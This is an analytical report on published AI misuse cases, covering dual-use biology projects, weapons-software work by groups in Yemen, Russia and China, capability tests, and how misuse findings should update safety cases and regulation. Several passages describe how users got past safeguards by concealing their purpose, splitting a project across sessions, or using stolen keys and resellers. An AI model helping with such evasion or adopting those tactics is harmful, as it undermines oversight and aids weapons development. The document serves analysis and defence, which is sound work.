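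Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited and consisted of "primarily clerical assistance". That description covered study ideation and design, which few scientists would call clerical. Anthropic also based the estimate partly on an inability claim, that neither model can perform biology research at an expert level. Virologists could check the quality of Claude's suggestions by reading the conversations, but Anthropic has not published them.

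### Three projects that passed by design

The third case involved orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox. A customer of a reseller used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a grant application for a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. Claude produced the whole document, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans, in about an hour. The reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the account operator's logins to proxies shared with a group of fake accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

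The application was about finding a gene that helps the virus disable its host's immune defenses, and confirming that the virus causes less disease without it. Weakened viruses can be useful for making vaccines, but someone who knows which gene matters could also try to preserve or strengthen its effect, or transfer the gene to another virus. The classifiers allowed the work because it had a legitimate use and its stated aim was to weaken the virus.

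In the fourth case, a researcher in a state-supported program used Claude to catalogue molecules from venomous animals and build software that optimized them. The stated goal was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. But some of the molecules could cause paralysis and derive from toxins whose export many governments control because they could be used as incapacitating agents. In the fifth case, a researcher in a national research program redesigned several toxins on a computer, also mostly for therapeutic purposes. The work included a protein from a hemorrhagic fever virus on the World Health Organization's list of priority diseases. The researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of the bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in quarterly progress reports.

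Anthropic says the classifiers let the last two projects through by design, because the classifiers are meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These researchers were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic gave no estimate of uplift for any of the three projects. It said only that Claude's help in its dual-use cases ranged from organizing documents to real acceleration of research. This omission is serious because the orthopoxvirus case involved a far more capable model than the avian influenza case. A model that drafts an application in an hour could save a scientist weeks of writing, but the laboratory would still have to do the experiments.

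### Why content alone can't settle it

Biologists call knowledge dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines. A classifier cannot reliably determine from a question about such a toxin which use the person has in mind.

Scientists may not know the purpose of their own research. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A user in a similar program today could describe a project honestly and still mislead Claude and Anthropic's investigators.

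Anthropic therefore looked at the context, and worried about the military institute in the chikungunya case, the vague progress reports in the toxin case, and several users' efforts to hide who and where they were. These are reasonable grounds for an investigation, but each has an innocent explanation. A scientist may keep a progress report vague to protect unpublished results. Anyone who wants to use Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it has to hide their location.

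The 30-day search of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" gives only a rough idea of how common dual-use research is, because Anthropic didn't say how many of the roughly 35 efforts it found had notable dual-use potential. It also didn't publish a similar search for researchers elsewhere, such as at American or European institutions, so readers can't tell whether dual-use work is unusually common among the scientists Anthropic is concerned about.

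Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in this field, and that only trusted access would make its most advanced biological capabilities safe to offer. Checks on users would have helped in the chikungunya case, where the institution mattered as much as the request. They would help less with a respected civilian scientist whose government plans to use the results in ways the scientist doesn't know about.

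### What Anthropic claims and how experts read the cases

Anthropic says the cases show that people associated with "state actors of concern" are doing significant dual-use research and routinely get around its access controls. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

According to Anthropic, tests of 2025 models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 clearly showed that they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can't give the same assurance about today's models, and it launched recent ones, most notably Fable 5, with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biology. It based this reasoning on the tests. It presented the five cases as evidence that people might actually use such abilities for harm, which tests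 can't show.

Some accounts went further than the evidence. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported as fact that the researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, told the New York Times that it contained chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI (quoted in Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who also read it early, thought it gave real-world support to fears that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

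Other experts thought the cases might show ordinary science. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told the physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that all the pathogens were existing public health threats in some part of the world, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. A military institute isn't proof of a weapons program either, since the US military also sponsors research on infectious diseases. Koblentz said the secrecy could be a sign of such a program, or of scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. He would want to see a researcher's publications and funding, and other evidence that the country had an active program. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European colleagues.

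Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better than Weber's. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so readers can't make the checks Koblentz described. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to weaponize the chikungunya research. The bans can still be justified, because Anthropic doesn't need proof of a weapons program to decide not to help a military institute make a virus more harmful.

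The five cases also reveal very little about what a beginner could do, because they concern trained scientists, most of them with institutional support. Yet the national security specialists surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology saw the main threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Of the more than 100 specialists, 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years.

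Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and disclosing them. But according to Gounder, he stressed that the company had done so voluntarily and that no US policy required developers to assess their models for such risks.

Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of people potentially misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Other developers' models may well have similar users. The chikungunya platform sent the requests Claude refused to a competitor's model. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not name that model or say whether it answered.

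### Six cases of conventional weapons work

The weapons cases are easier to interpret because the users made their goals much clearer. The most advanced case involved a group in northern Yemen, labeled GTG-87001, which Volz identified from the context as the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia. The group had three programs: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle.

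The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software, which steers and stabilizes a weapon in flight. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the code. They hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests.

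The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude to help work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that run offline without Claude.

The failed launch is weak evidence that Claude's help was poor, because the fault could have been in the rocket's hardware and engineers expect early tests to fail. The group stated the ballistic missile and the glide vehicle as goals, and no one has seen it fly either one. Schneier (2026) singled out this case in *Using AI for Weapons Development* before he had finished reading Anthropic's report. *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026) presented the weapons cases as a sign of what is to come.

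In mid-May 2026, a second group, GTG-27005, began a project to build a swarm of explosive drones that could attack autonomously. Anthropic judged that the group was a small team of freelancers in Russia, not a state body, and that it had ties to a regional university. The group claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and two state technology programs, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the group were used only for ordinary freelance work.

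Claude helped write the software that coordinated the drones, steered them to their targets and located enemy drone operators. The team designed the system so that a small onboard AI model could choose a target, including a person, and order the detonation without human approval. The team trained another model on Ukrainian combat footage to distinguish "enemy" from "friendly" equipment, and repeatedly used a point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as the demonstration target. It ran simulations and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic did not report that the swarm had flown.

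Two of the other four cases also involved designing weapons systems, and the last two involved procurement and intelligence:

- GTG-17001, whom Anthropic associates with a Chinese defense manufacturer, drafted a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. Claude played a hostile reviewer and criticized each draft.
- GTG-17002, a Chinese defense researcher, built about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defenses. Partway through, the researcher changed the default simulation to 12 targets in Taiwan.
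- GTG-27006, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, looked for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European goods. Briefings that Claude helped write for the manager's director openly described this as a way around European trade controls.
- GTG-17003, who claimed to lead a team of three defense intelligence writers in China, collected public information on American directed-energy weapons and their suppliers.

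Anthropic says the groups in the four design cases already had expertise in their weapons and access to the hardware. Claude therefore mainly saved them skilled labor, which matters a great deal to a group that can't hire enough engineers. The procurement case shows the same difficulty as the biological ones, because a request for a price quote is mundane and Anthropic could recognize the scheme only by reading many requests together.

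### New tests and classifiers

On the day it published the threat report, Anthropic also released *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which reports tests of how well models find people and write software for weapons. In one test, models had to work out where social media photos were taken. Mythos Preview's median error over 6,000 photos was 37 kilometers. In an earlier study of a similar game, the best human players had a median error of 151 kilometers, although they were looking at street scenes.

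In the main weapons test, each model wrote software to guide a simulated drone into a vehicle. The model had 12 launches per trial and could revise its code after each one. The table shows the share of launches that hit.

| Model | Parked, brightly colored vehicle | Same vehicle at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
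| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

No model consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around them. Opus 5, which was publicly available, did better than the two Mythos models, so withholding those from the public did not keep the best model for this task out of reach. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, was far behind on this test but came closer at dropping a simulated payload on a stationary target. It got within five meters on 83% of flights, compared with 92% for Sonnet 5.

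Anthropic acknowledges that simulations can't replace hardware tests and that it did not measure uplift directly. It regards the results as a lower bound, because a real engineer could search the internet, correct the model's mistakes and test the weapon outdoors. It also argues that the threat doesn't depend on simulations, since its investigators had found people "successfully using models for this kind of work". The cases support that claim if success means producing usable software, but they don't show that anyone has used Claude to build a working guided weapon.

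It is also hard to connect the scores with the cases. Anthropic's account of the Yemeni group names Claude Code but not the model running in it, and scores can differ widely between models. On the easiest drone setting, the gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 was 75 percentage points. Still, field evidence and capability tests rarely appear side by side, and they are more informative together than either is alone. The cases show that people want this help, and the tests give a rough idea of how much better it is getting.

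The new classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives are a more direct response to the cases. Anthropic said it introduced the weapons classifiers after finding the misuse, and conceded that they "will be imperfect" because engineers use the same skills for civilian work. It has not published how many weapons requests they catch or how many legitimate requests they block. The classifiers also can't affect the Yemeni group's offline tools, or the model that GTG-17002 ran on its own network alongside Claude.

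## What an observed case can prove about a safety claim

Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write rocket guidance software. The case established that weapons builders use Claude, but much less about how dangerous Claude is. A single case can refute some safety claims outright. Judging other claims requires information that case studies rarely contain, such as how many similar users the company missed and what those users would have done without the model.

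### From one case to four kinds of claim

Claims that a model cannot do something are the easiest to refute, because one well-documented counterexample is enough. GTG-1002's espionage campaign refutes any claim that Claude cannot do most of the technical work of a break-in. It does not refute the narrower claim that Claude cannot run a whole campaign by itself, because people chose the targets and built the framework. Developers usually claim only that a model can't give *meaningful* help, so refuting that claim also requires showing that the help made a difference. The Yemeni group's case does not clearly show this, because the group got software from Claude but, as far as Anthropic knows, no working weapon.

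A lack of cases is much weaker evidence for an inability claim. If nobody has caught a terrorist using a model to make a pathogen, the model may be unable to help, but it's also possible that no terrorist has tried or that investigators missed one who did. A developer can't use an inability claim to interpret a case and then count the case as evidence for the claim. Anthropic's low estimate of uplift in the avian influenza case rested partly on an inability claim, so the case adds little independent support for that claim.

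Most published cases count both against and for a safeguard claim, because the user got some help before the company noticed. The ban is the least informative part, because nearly every published case ends with one. How long the user had and how much harm they did in that time matter more. A ShinyHunters affiliate took over one victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so even detection within a day would have been too late for that victim. The harm can also continue after the ban. Anthropic reports that GTG-50029, the lone political hacker, tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would infect the systems again.

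A high refusal rate can conceal a serious failure. In one of Anthropic's distillation cases, an AI lab trying to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train its own model sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. The vast majority failed, but the lab used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. If a safeguard stopped 99% of such attempts, for example, 120 of 12,000 would still get through, and the lab needed only a few.

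A case can also reveal a kind of attacker missing from the developer's threat model. One case is enough to justify adding that kind of attacker, but it can't show how much weight to give it. Anthropic's biological cases all involved trained scientists. A company that investigates hidden access from state institutions will naturally find scientists, so these cases are poor evidence of how many novices are attempting similar misuse.

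The claim that the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how often harm occurs and how bad it is. Readers need an estimate of the undetected cases to judge that claim.

### What a clean record rules out

If serious campaigns arise randomly and independently at an average rate of L a year, and a company detects each one with probability d, it would detect Ld campaigns a year on average. The chance of detecting none in a year is then e^(−Ld), which falls to 5% when Ld is about 3. A year without a detection therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/d.

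The table works this out for three illustrative values of d, and adds the limit that applies if the company finds one campaign.

| Chance of detecting each campaign (d) | Highest yearly rate not ruled out if the company finds none | Highest yearly rate not ruled out if it finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 95 |

Finding one campaign instead of none raises the limit by a little more than half, while a mistake about the detection rate d can change it tenfold. A company that cites a clean record as evidence of safety should therefore also say how good it is at finding misuse and why it thinks so.

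Some evidence on detection comes from a related problem, misbehavior by AI agents themselves. *Deviant Machines* (2026) borrows the criminologists' term "dark figure" for offenses that are never recorded, and notes that Anthropic's first scan for incidents of agent misbehavior missed one of four. Hugging Face's first automated scan after it was attacked found a quarter of the secrets that were later recovered by reconstructing the attacker's methods. Those investigators were searching their own records for something specific, and a company looking for a careful person among millions of customers may well do worse.

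The calculation is also too favorable to the developer because it assumes that every campaign is equally likely to be detected. Skilled attackers are harder to notice and can often do more damage. If d were 0.5 for careless extortionists and 0.05 for an intelligence service, a company could know a fair amount about extortion and almost nothing about espionage.

Catastrophes pose the opposite problem, since everyone would notice one but they are too rare for their rate to be estimated by counting. Ten years without one would rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year, which is three million times the limit of one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. A company cannot show from its record that it meets such a standard, so it has to argue from tests and from smaller incidents that might have become catastrophes.

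A verbal rating such as "very low" avoids this difficulty, but readers can't tell how many cases would contradict it or how serious those cases would have to be.

### How far a case should lower confidence

Most cases should change confidence in a safeguard claim without refuting it, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the size of the change. Suppose someone is 80% confident in a claim, which is odds of four to one. A company then publishes a case that would be three times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true. The odds fall to four to three, and confidence drops to 57%. If the case would be only 1.1 times as likely, confidence stays near 78%. These numbers are illustrative, but the gap between them is the reason to ask what a case would look like if the safeguards worked.

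Weak cases add up if they are independent. Ten cases, each 1.1 times likelier if the safety claim is false than if it is true, would lower confidence in the claim from 80% to about 61%. A long report of weak cases can therefore still be weaker evidence than one revealing case. However, cases are often not independent. If several stem from the same reseller or the same gap in the classifiers, they are closer to one piece of evidence.

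Some cases should raise confidence in the classifiers. The avian influenza researcher used only weak models, as one would expect if classifiers guarded the stronger ones. If that were half as likely with poor classifiers as with good ones, someone who was 80% confident that the classifiers were good should become about 89% confident. The orthopoxvirus case is harder to judge, because Anthropic can reply that its classifiers were never meant to block such work. That reply is fair only if Anthropic had decided this beforehand, since a developer that changes what its classifiers are meant to block after each case will never have to lower its confidence.

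The strength of a case as evidence also depends on how likely the company was to publish it. A company may report an impressive block whether its classifiers usually work or seldom do, so the report barely helps readers tell which is true. An embarrassing case is more informative because the company had less reason to choose it. Anthropic's admission that no safeguard intervened in one Chinese surveillance case is better evidence about its safeguards than most of its reported successes.

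### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's study of 832 banned hackers avoids some of the problems of single cases but illustrates the others. Guru and colleagues summarized what each user did and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, producing 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

Most users wanted help preparing attacks. Two-thirds used AI to write malware, and only 54 of the 832 users used it for lateral movement (going from one computer to another inside a hacked network). In the second half of the year, use of AI for phishing fell by 8.6%, while use for finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. Attackers seem to have been giving AI more of the work that comes after a break-in.

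The table shows how the points in each user's risk score were divided.

| Part of the score | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, links to known threats, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how easily the user could automate it |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences |

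Guru and colleagues add the parts of their risk score together, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them. Multiplying would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim, and Anthropic wants to notice that person early. But the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. They are "measures of how concerning an AI-involved misuse case is". The rise in the share of accounts at medium risk or above, from 33% to 56%, therefore means that the accounts became more worrying by Anthropic's standards, not that more attacks worked.

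Anthropic's own systems supply part of the score. Claude grades the users' technical skill, and the company's safety classifiers help rate the impact. If a classifier underrates some kind of attack, the score will too, so it is poorly suited to judging the classifiers. Guru and colleagues found that removing the skill grade hardly changed the ranking of users. That is reassuring about Claude's grading but does not test the classifiers' contribution.

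An analyst who only counted techniques could easily have overlooked GTG-1002, the most dangerous user in the study. It had the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. It stood out because its software let Claude chain the techniques together and act on the results, which ATT&CK had no entry for.

Verizon's annual study of data breaches, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), analyzed the first 11 months of Anthropic's data, which covered 793 users. Anthropic had rated fewer than 1% of them as high or critical risk, so almost all of the increase that Guru and colleagues found was probably a shift from low to medium risk.

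In the same report, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns about such percentages. Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, but an organization does not have a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack, because the figure covers only attacks that succeeded, that somebody noticed, and that reached Verizon's data. Likewise, Anthropic's 56% covers only people who chose Claude, got caught, and left a detailed trail, so it isn't the share of all malicious hackers on Claude who pose at least a medium risk. A rising share in a selected sample also can't support Guru and colleagues' statement that the number of attackers using AI is growing.

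Selection may also have distorted the comparison between beginners and experts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. This small gap is consistent with AI letting beginners attempt what once took training. But a beginner who gave up after two questions would probably have left too little detail to enter the sample, so the gap among all users could be wider.

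The study is much better evidence of minimums. At least 54 people used AI to help them move through hacked networks, and at least 560 used it to write malware. A developer that claimed its users never did these things would be wrong, however the sample was chosen.

Unlike most readers of threat reports, Verizon could also compare what attackers asked AI for with what happened to victims. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, yet Verizon found that phishing's share of actual breaches had barely changed in several years. AI was apparently not making phishing much more effective against organizations. But the number of attacks can grow while phishing's share stays the same, and Verizon's data leave out fraud against individuals.

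The evidence on software flaws is harder to interpret. Exploiting them made up 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for gaining access. It has also become the most common way into breached organizations, at 31%, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). AI may have contributed, but organizations also fully fixed only 26% of critical flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, which would have helped attackers even without AI.

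### Would another tool have served as well?

A developer can accept that a case happened and still argue that its model made no difference. OpenAI made this argument in February 2024, when it wrote that GPT-4 offered hackers little beyond what public tools already allowed. The argument is worth considering because uplift is defined by comparison with what an attacker could do without the model. If the attacker would have done the same damage with a different program, withholding the model would not have prevented it.

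Verizon's analysis provides the best evidence that people who misuse an AI model could often get the same help elsewhere. Verizon counted how many known hacking programs already used each technique that Anthropic's banned users had sought help with. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none. The techniques came from ATT&CK, which lists only known ones, so this method could not have found a new one. Still, the result suggests that most of these users were asking for things that existing software could do. Other AI models are often available too, as the virologists' covert platform showed.

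But the existence of a tool doesn't mean that a given person can use it. The 55 programs don't choose a target, adapt to an unfamiliar network, or explain an error message to a beginner. The British ransomware seller could presumably have found plenty of existing ransomware, yet apparently couldn't build the product without Claude. Attackers' behavior also suggests they don't regard the alternatives as equal. They steal keys and pay resellers for access to particular models, and GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude. Habit or reputation may explain some of this, but people seldom go to such trouble for something they can easily replace.

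The substitute may also have gained some of its ability from the model it would replace. Anthropic says that between May and July 2026 it observed more than 151 million exchanges in a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba to train its Qwen models on Claude's answers. It adds that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, but if its account is right, a developer can't treat the strength of rival models as independent of its own releases.

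The argument that a model was replaceable is also a problem when every developer makes it. Each could truthfully say that the other models were available, even though attackers would be much worse off if all the developers had effective safeguards.

A developer can therefore defend a claim about uplift by arguing that the attacker could have used something else, provided it tests that argument by comparing how well people do a task with its model and with the best alternative. The difference will probably vary by task, as Kimi K3's uneven results in Anthropic's weapons tests suggest. The argument doesn't help a safeguard claim. If a company said its protections would stop an attacker and they didn't, the claim was false, whatever else the attacker could have used.

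### Do cases from older models still count?

The other common reply is that a case involved an old model and that newer ones have better protection. This is often a fair point, because safety arguments are normally about a particular model with particular safeguards. After the start of the period that Guru and colleagues studied, Anthropic added real-time safeguards to its most capable models to block requests for things such as ransomware. It also began to allow only security professionals it had checked to use the models for some techniques that both attackers and defenders use. A hacker's success without those protections is weak evidence about how well they work.

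Anthropic can also point out that it found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. Lack of interest probably isn't the whole explanation, given how hard GTG-50020 tried to get an unreleased model. But these models are new, and a short record rules out much less. If a model has been public for three months, finding no campaigns rules out only rates above about 12/d campaigns a year. With an illustrative d of 0.5, that limit is 24 a year, four times the limit after a full year without a detection.

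Many of the attackers' methods work on any model. People lie about who they are, split a project into harmless-looking pieces, and use stolen keys to hide their identity. A better classifier may detect the lies or the split projects, but a developer should have to show this by testing the new safeguards against the methods from the old cases. Older models also stay in use. The avian influenza researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 only when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, so a company assessing its total risk has to include its weaker models.

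A misuse case involving an older model is usually good evidence against a claim that a newer model is unable to cause the same harm, and may even understate the danger. If the older model could help someone break into a company, a more capable successor can almost certainly do so too once someone gets past its safeguards. The case is evidence against a claim that the newer model's safeguards work only to the extent that they share the old safeguards' weaknesses.

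Guru and colleagues treat the misuse of available models as a guide to how people will probably misuse more capable ones. This is a sensible default because investigators need time to find and understand a case, and the developer has often released a newer model by the time they publish it. A developer that excluded every case involving an older model could exclude nearly all of them.

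## Methods and laws that would tie misuse findings to risk assessments

A company can catch a dangerous user, ban the account and publish a report without anyone reconsidering the safety argument for the model. Researchers have proposed methods that would make this review routine, and the EU and three US states have adopted rules on assessing and reporting AI risk. The EU's code gives developers the clearest duty to reassess a model after misuse. The state laws deal with catastrophes and, as far as anyone knows, would not have required a report on any of the misuse cases published so far.

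### Safety cases that change after release

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes research on AI safety cases for neglecting what happens to the argument after release. Engineers know the problem from other industries, where a safety case can become "shelf-ware", a document that nobody maintains.

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed the dynamic safety case as a remedy. The developer attaches monitored indicators to the claims in its argument and revises the argument when an indicator gives a bad reading. Researchers on automated vehicles take a similar approach. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), evidence from vehicles on the road is the main source for improving the safety argument, and the argument should never be invalid while the vehicles are in service, which is a much stricter standard than an annual review.

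*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the idea to AI. Its "living" safety case includes trends in incidents and indicators linked to particular claims, with timestamps and a record of the system version each piece of evidence concerns. Threat reports often lack that record because they seldom name the exact model.

Suppose a developer claims to detect hackers within a day, and tracks the time between each attacker's first harmful request and the ban. One stolen key that the ShinyHunters affiliates used stayed active for about three weeks. A case like that would exceed the one-day limit, and the developer would have to improve its detection or withdraw the claim.

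Such an indicator can also look better when detection is worse. A developer that misses every slow, careful attacker will report a shorter average time to detection than one that eventually finds them. Automated monitoring alone won't fix this. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

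Field evidence is easiest to use when a safety case states its premises. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers countered with a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024 and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Neither accident involved a language model, but both counted against that premise. The reviewers also wanted the safety case to specify what observed behavior would invalidate it.

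### From evasion time to expected harm

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues goes further and puts a number on what a weakened safeguard would cost. The developer works through these steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need answered.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests past the safeguards. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the unprotected model. Contractors earn bonuses for success and hold no shares in the company, so they have no reason to go easy on it.
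3. The developer measures bans separately. It doesn't ban the red-teamers, which would interrupt the test, but adds time to their scores whenever it would have banned them. A second team finds out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
4. The developer combines the results into a curve, E(r), which gives the extra time a person needs to get r requests answered.
5. It feeds the curve into a model of expected harm.

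In that model, the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards increase the time needed to reach a given chance of success. A novice who sends Q requests a day would need r/Q days to send r requests to an unprotected assistant. If safeguards add E(r) days, the same novice needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success. The uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant.

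In an invented example, twenty novices a year attempt an attack that takes 100 days with an unprotected assistant. If half of them are willing to work that long, and a tenth of those who finish succeed, the model predicts one success a year. Safeguards add 150 days, and only a tenth of the novices would keep going for 250 days, so the prediction falls to 0.2. If there would have been 0.1 successes a year without any assistant, the uplift is the remaining 0.1 successes a year multiplied by the damage from each.

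Suppose investigators then discover that people are evading the safeguards with only 20 extra days of work, and that 40% of novices would persist for 120 days. The prediction rises to 0.8 successes and the uplift to 0.7, seven times the earlier estimate. A single finding about evasion could therefore change the risk estimate a great deal if someone added it to the calculation.

Misuse investigations could inform most parts of the argument:

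| What investigators find | What the developer should revisit |
|---|---|
| Real users evade safeguards faster than the red team did | The evasion curve, and the claim that red-teamers are more capable than novices |
| More people attempt the harm than expected | The number of attempts, a |
| Users keep trying for months | The distribution of time people will spend, f(t) |
| Banned users return within days | The time added for each ban |
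| The users are trained scientists | The claim that helping novices is the only way the model adds serious risk |

Once the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to correct the problem. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, and the risk takes three months to cross the limit.

A month is enough in that simulation only if the developer notices the jailbreak within the first two months. The hackers who attacked Vietnamese infrastructure used Claude over a nine-month campaign, so developers can't safely assume they will detect misuse that quickly. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and concede that they have no solution for harms that happen quickly. Those harms include much hacking, since a break-in can take only hours.

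They also describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* identifies the same weakness, noting that red-teaming can measure how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research. The model is still useful without precise numbers, because a developer using it must write down assumptions that a real misuse case could contradict.

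### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but it names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

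Signatories must monitor each model while it is on the market. The code's examples include looking for patterns of use in known malware and collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow. Threat intelligence teams do this kind of work. The developer must use the information to judge whether the risk is still acceptable and whether to update its Model Report, the risk assessment it sends to the EU's AI Office.

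The Model Report must justify the decision to accept the risk and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The developer must update the report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents and near misses, which are situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Misuse that a developer catches before anyone is harmed can therefore be a reason to reassess the risk.

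The incident can also involve a "similar model", meaning one that, as far as the developer knows, has materially similar capabilities. The code doesn't limit this to the developer's own models, so a serious case in an Anthropic report could oblige OpenAI or Google to look again at a comparable model of their own. A developer also can't dismiss a case just because it involved an older model.

Reporting to the authorities requires actual harm. The developer must send a first report within a set time of learning that its model was involved, directly or indirectly:

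- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

A campaign like GTG-1002 would seem to qualify under the five-day rule, because the hackers got into several organizations. Anthropic spent ten days mapping that operation, so a first report would have been due halfway through. The final report must include a root cause analysis of the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Jen Easterly and other critics wanted much the same information about GTG-1002, but under the code developers give it to officials.

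Other triggers, such as a breach of fundamental rights obligations, are vaguer. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues that a developer can't test for such a breach until someone has translated the obligations into signs it can see in its data. The Malian surveillance system, for example, could do grave harm to people's rights, but it is unclear how EU obligations would apply to an intelligence service in Mali.

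The code also leaves the developer to decide whether a misuse case has materially undermined its argument. Whatever it decides, it must normally update the Model Report for its most capable models every six months, with a changelog explaining what changed and why. But the public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so it might never learn that a misuse case altered a rating, even if the changelog shows it.

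### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027. All three use nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

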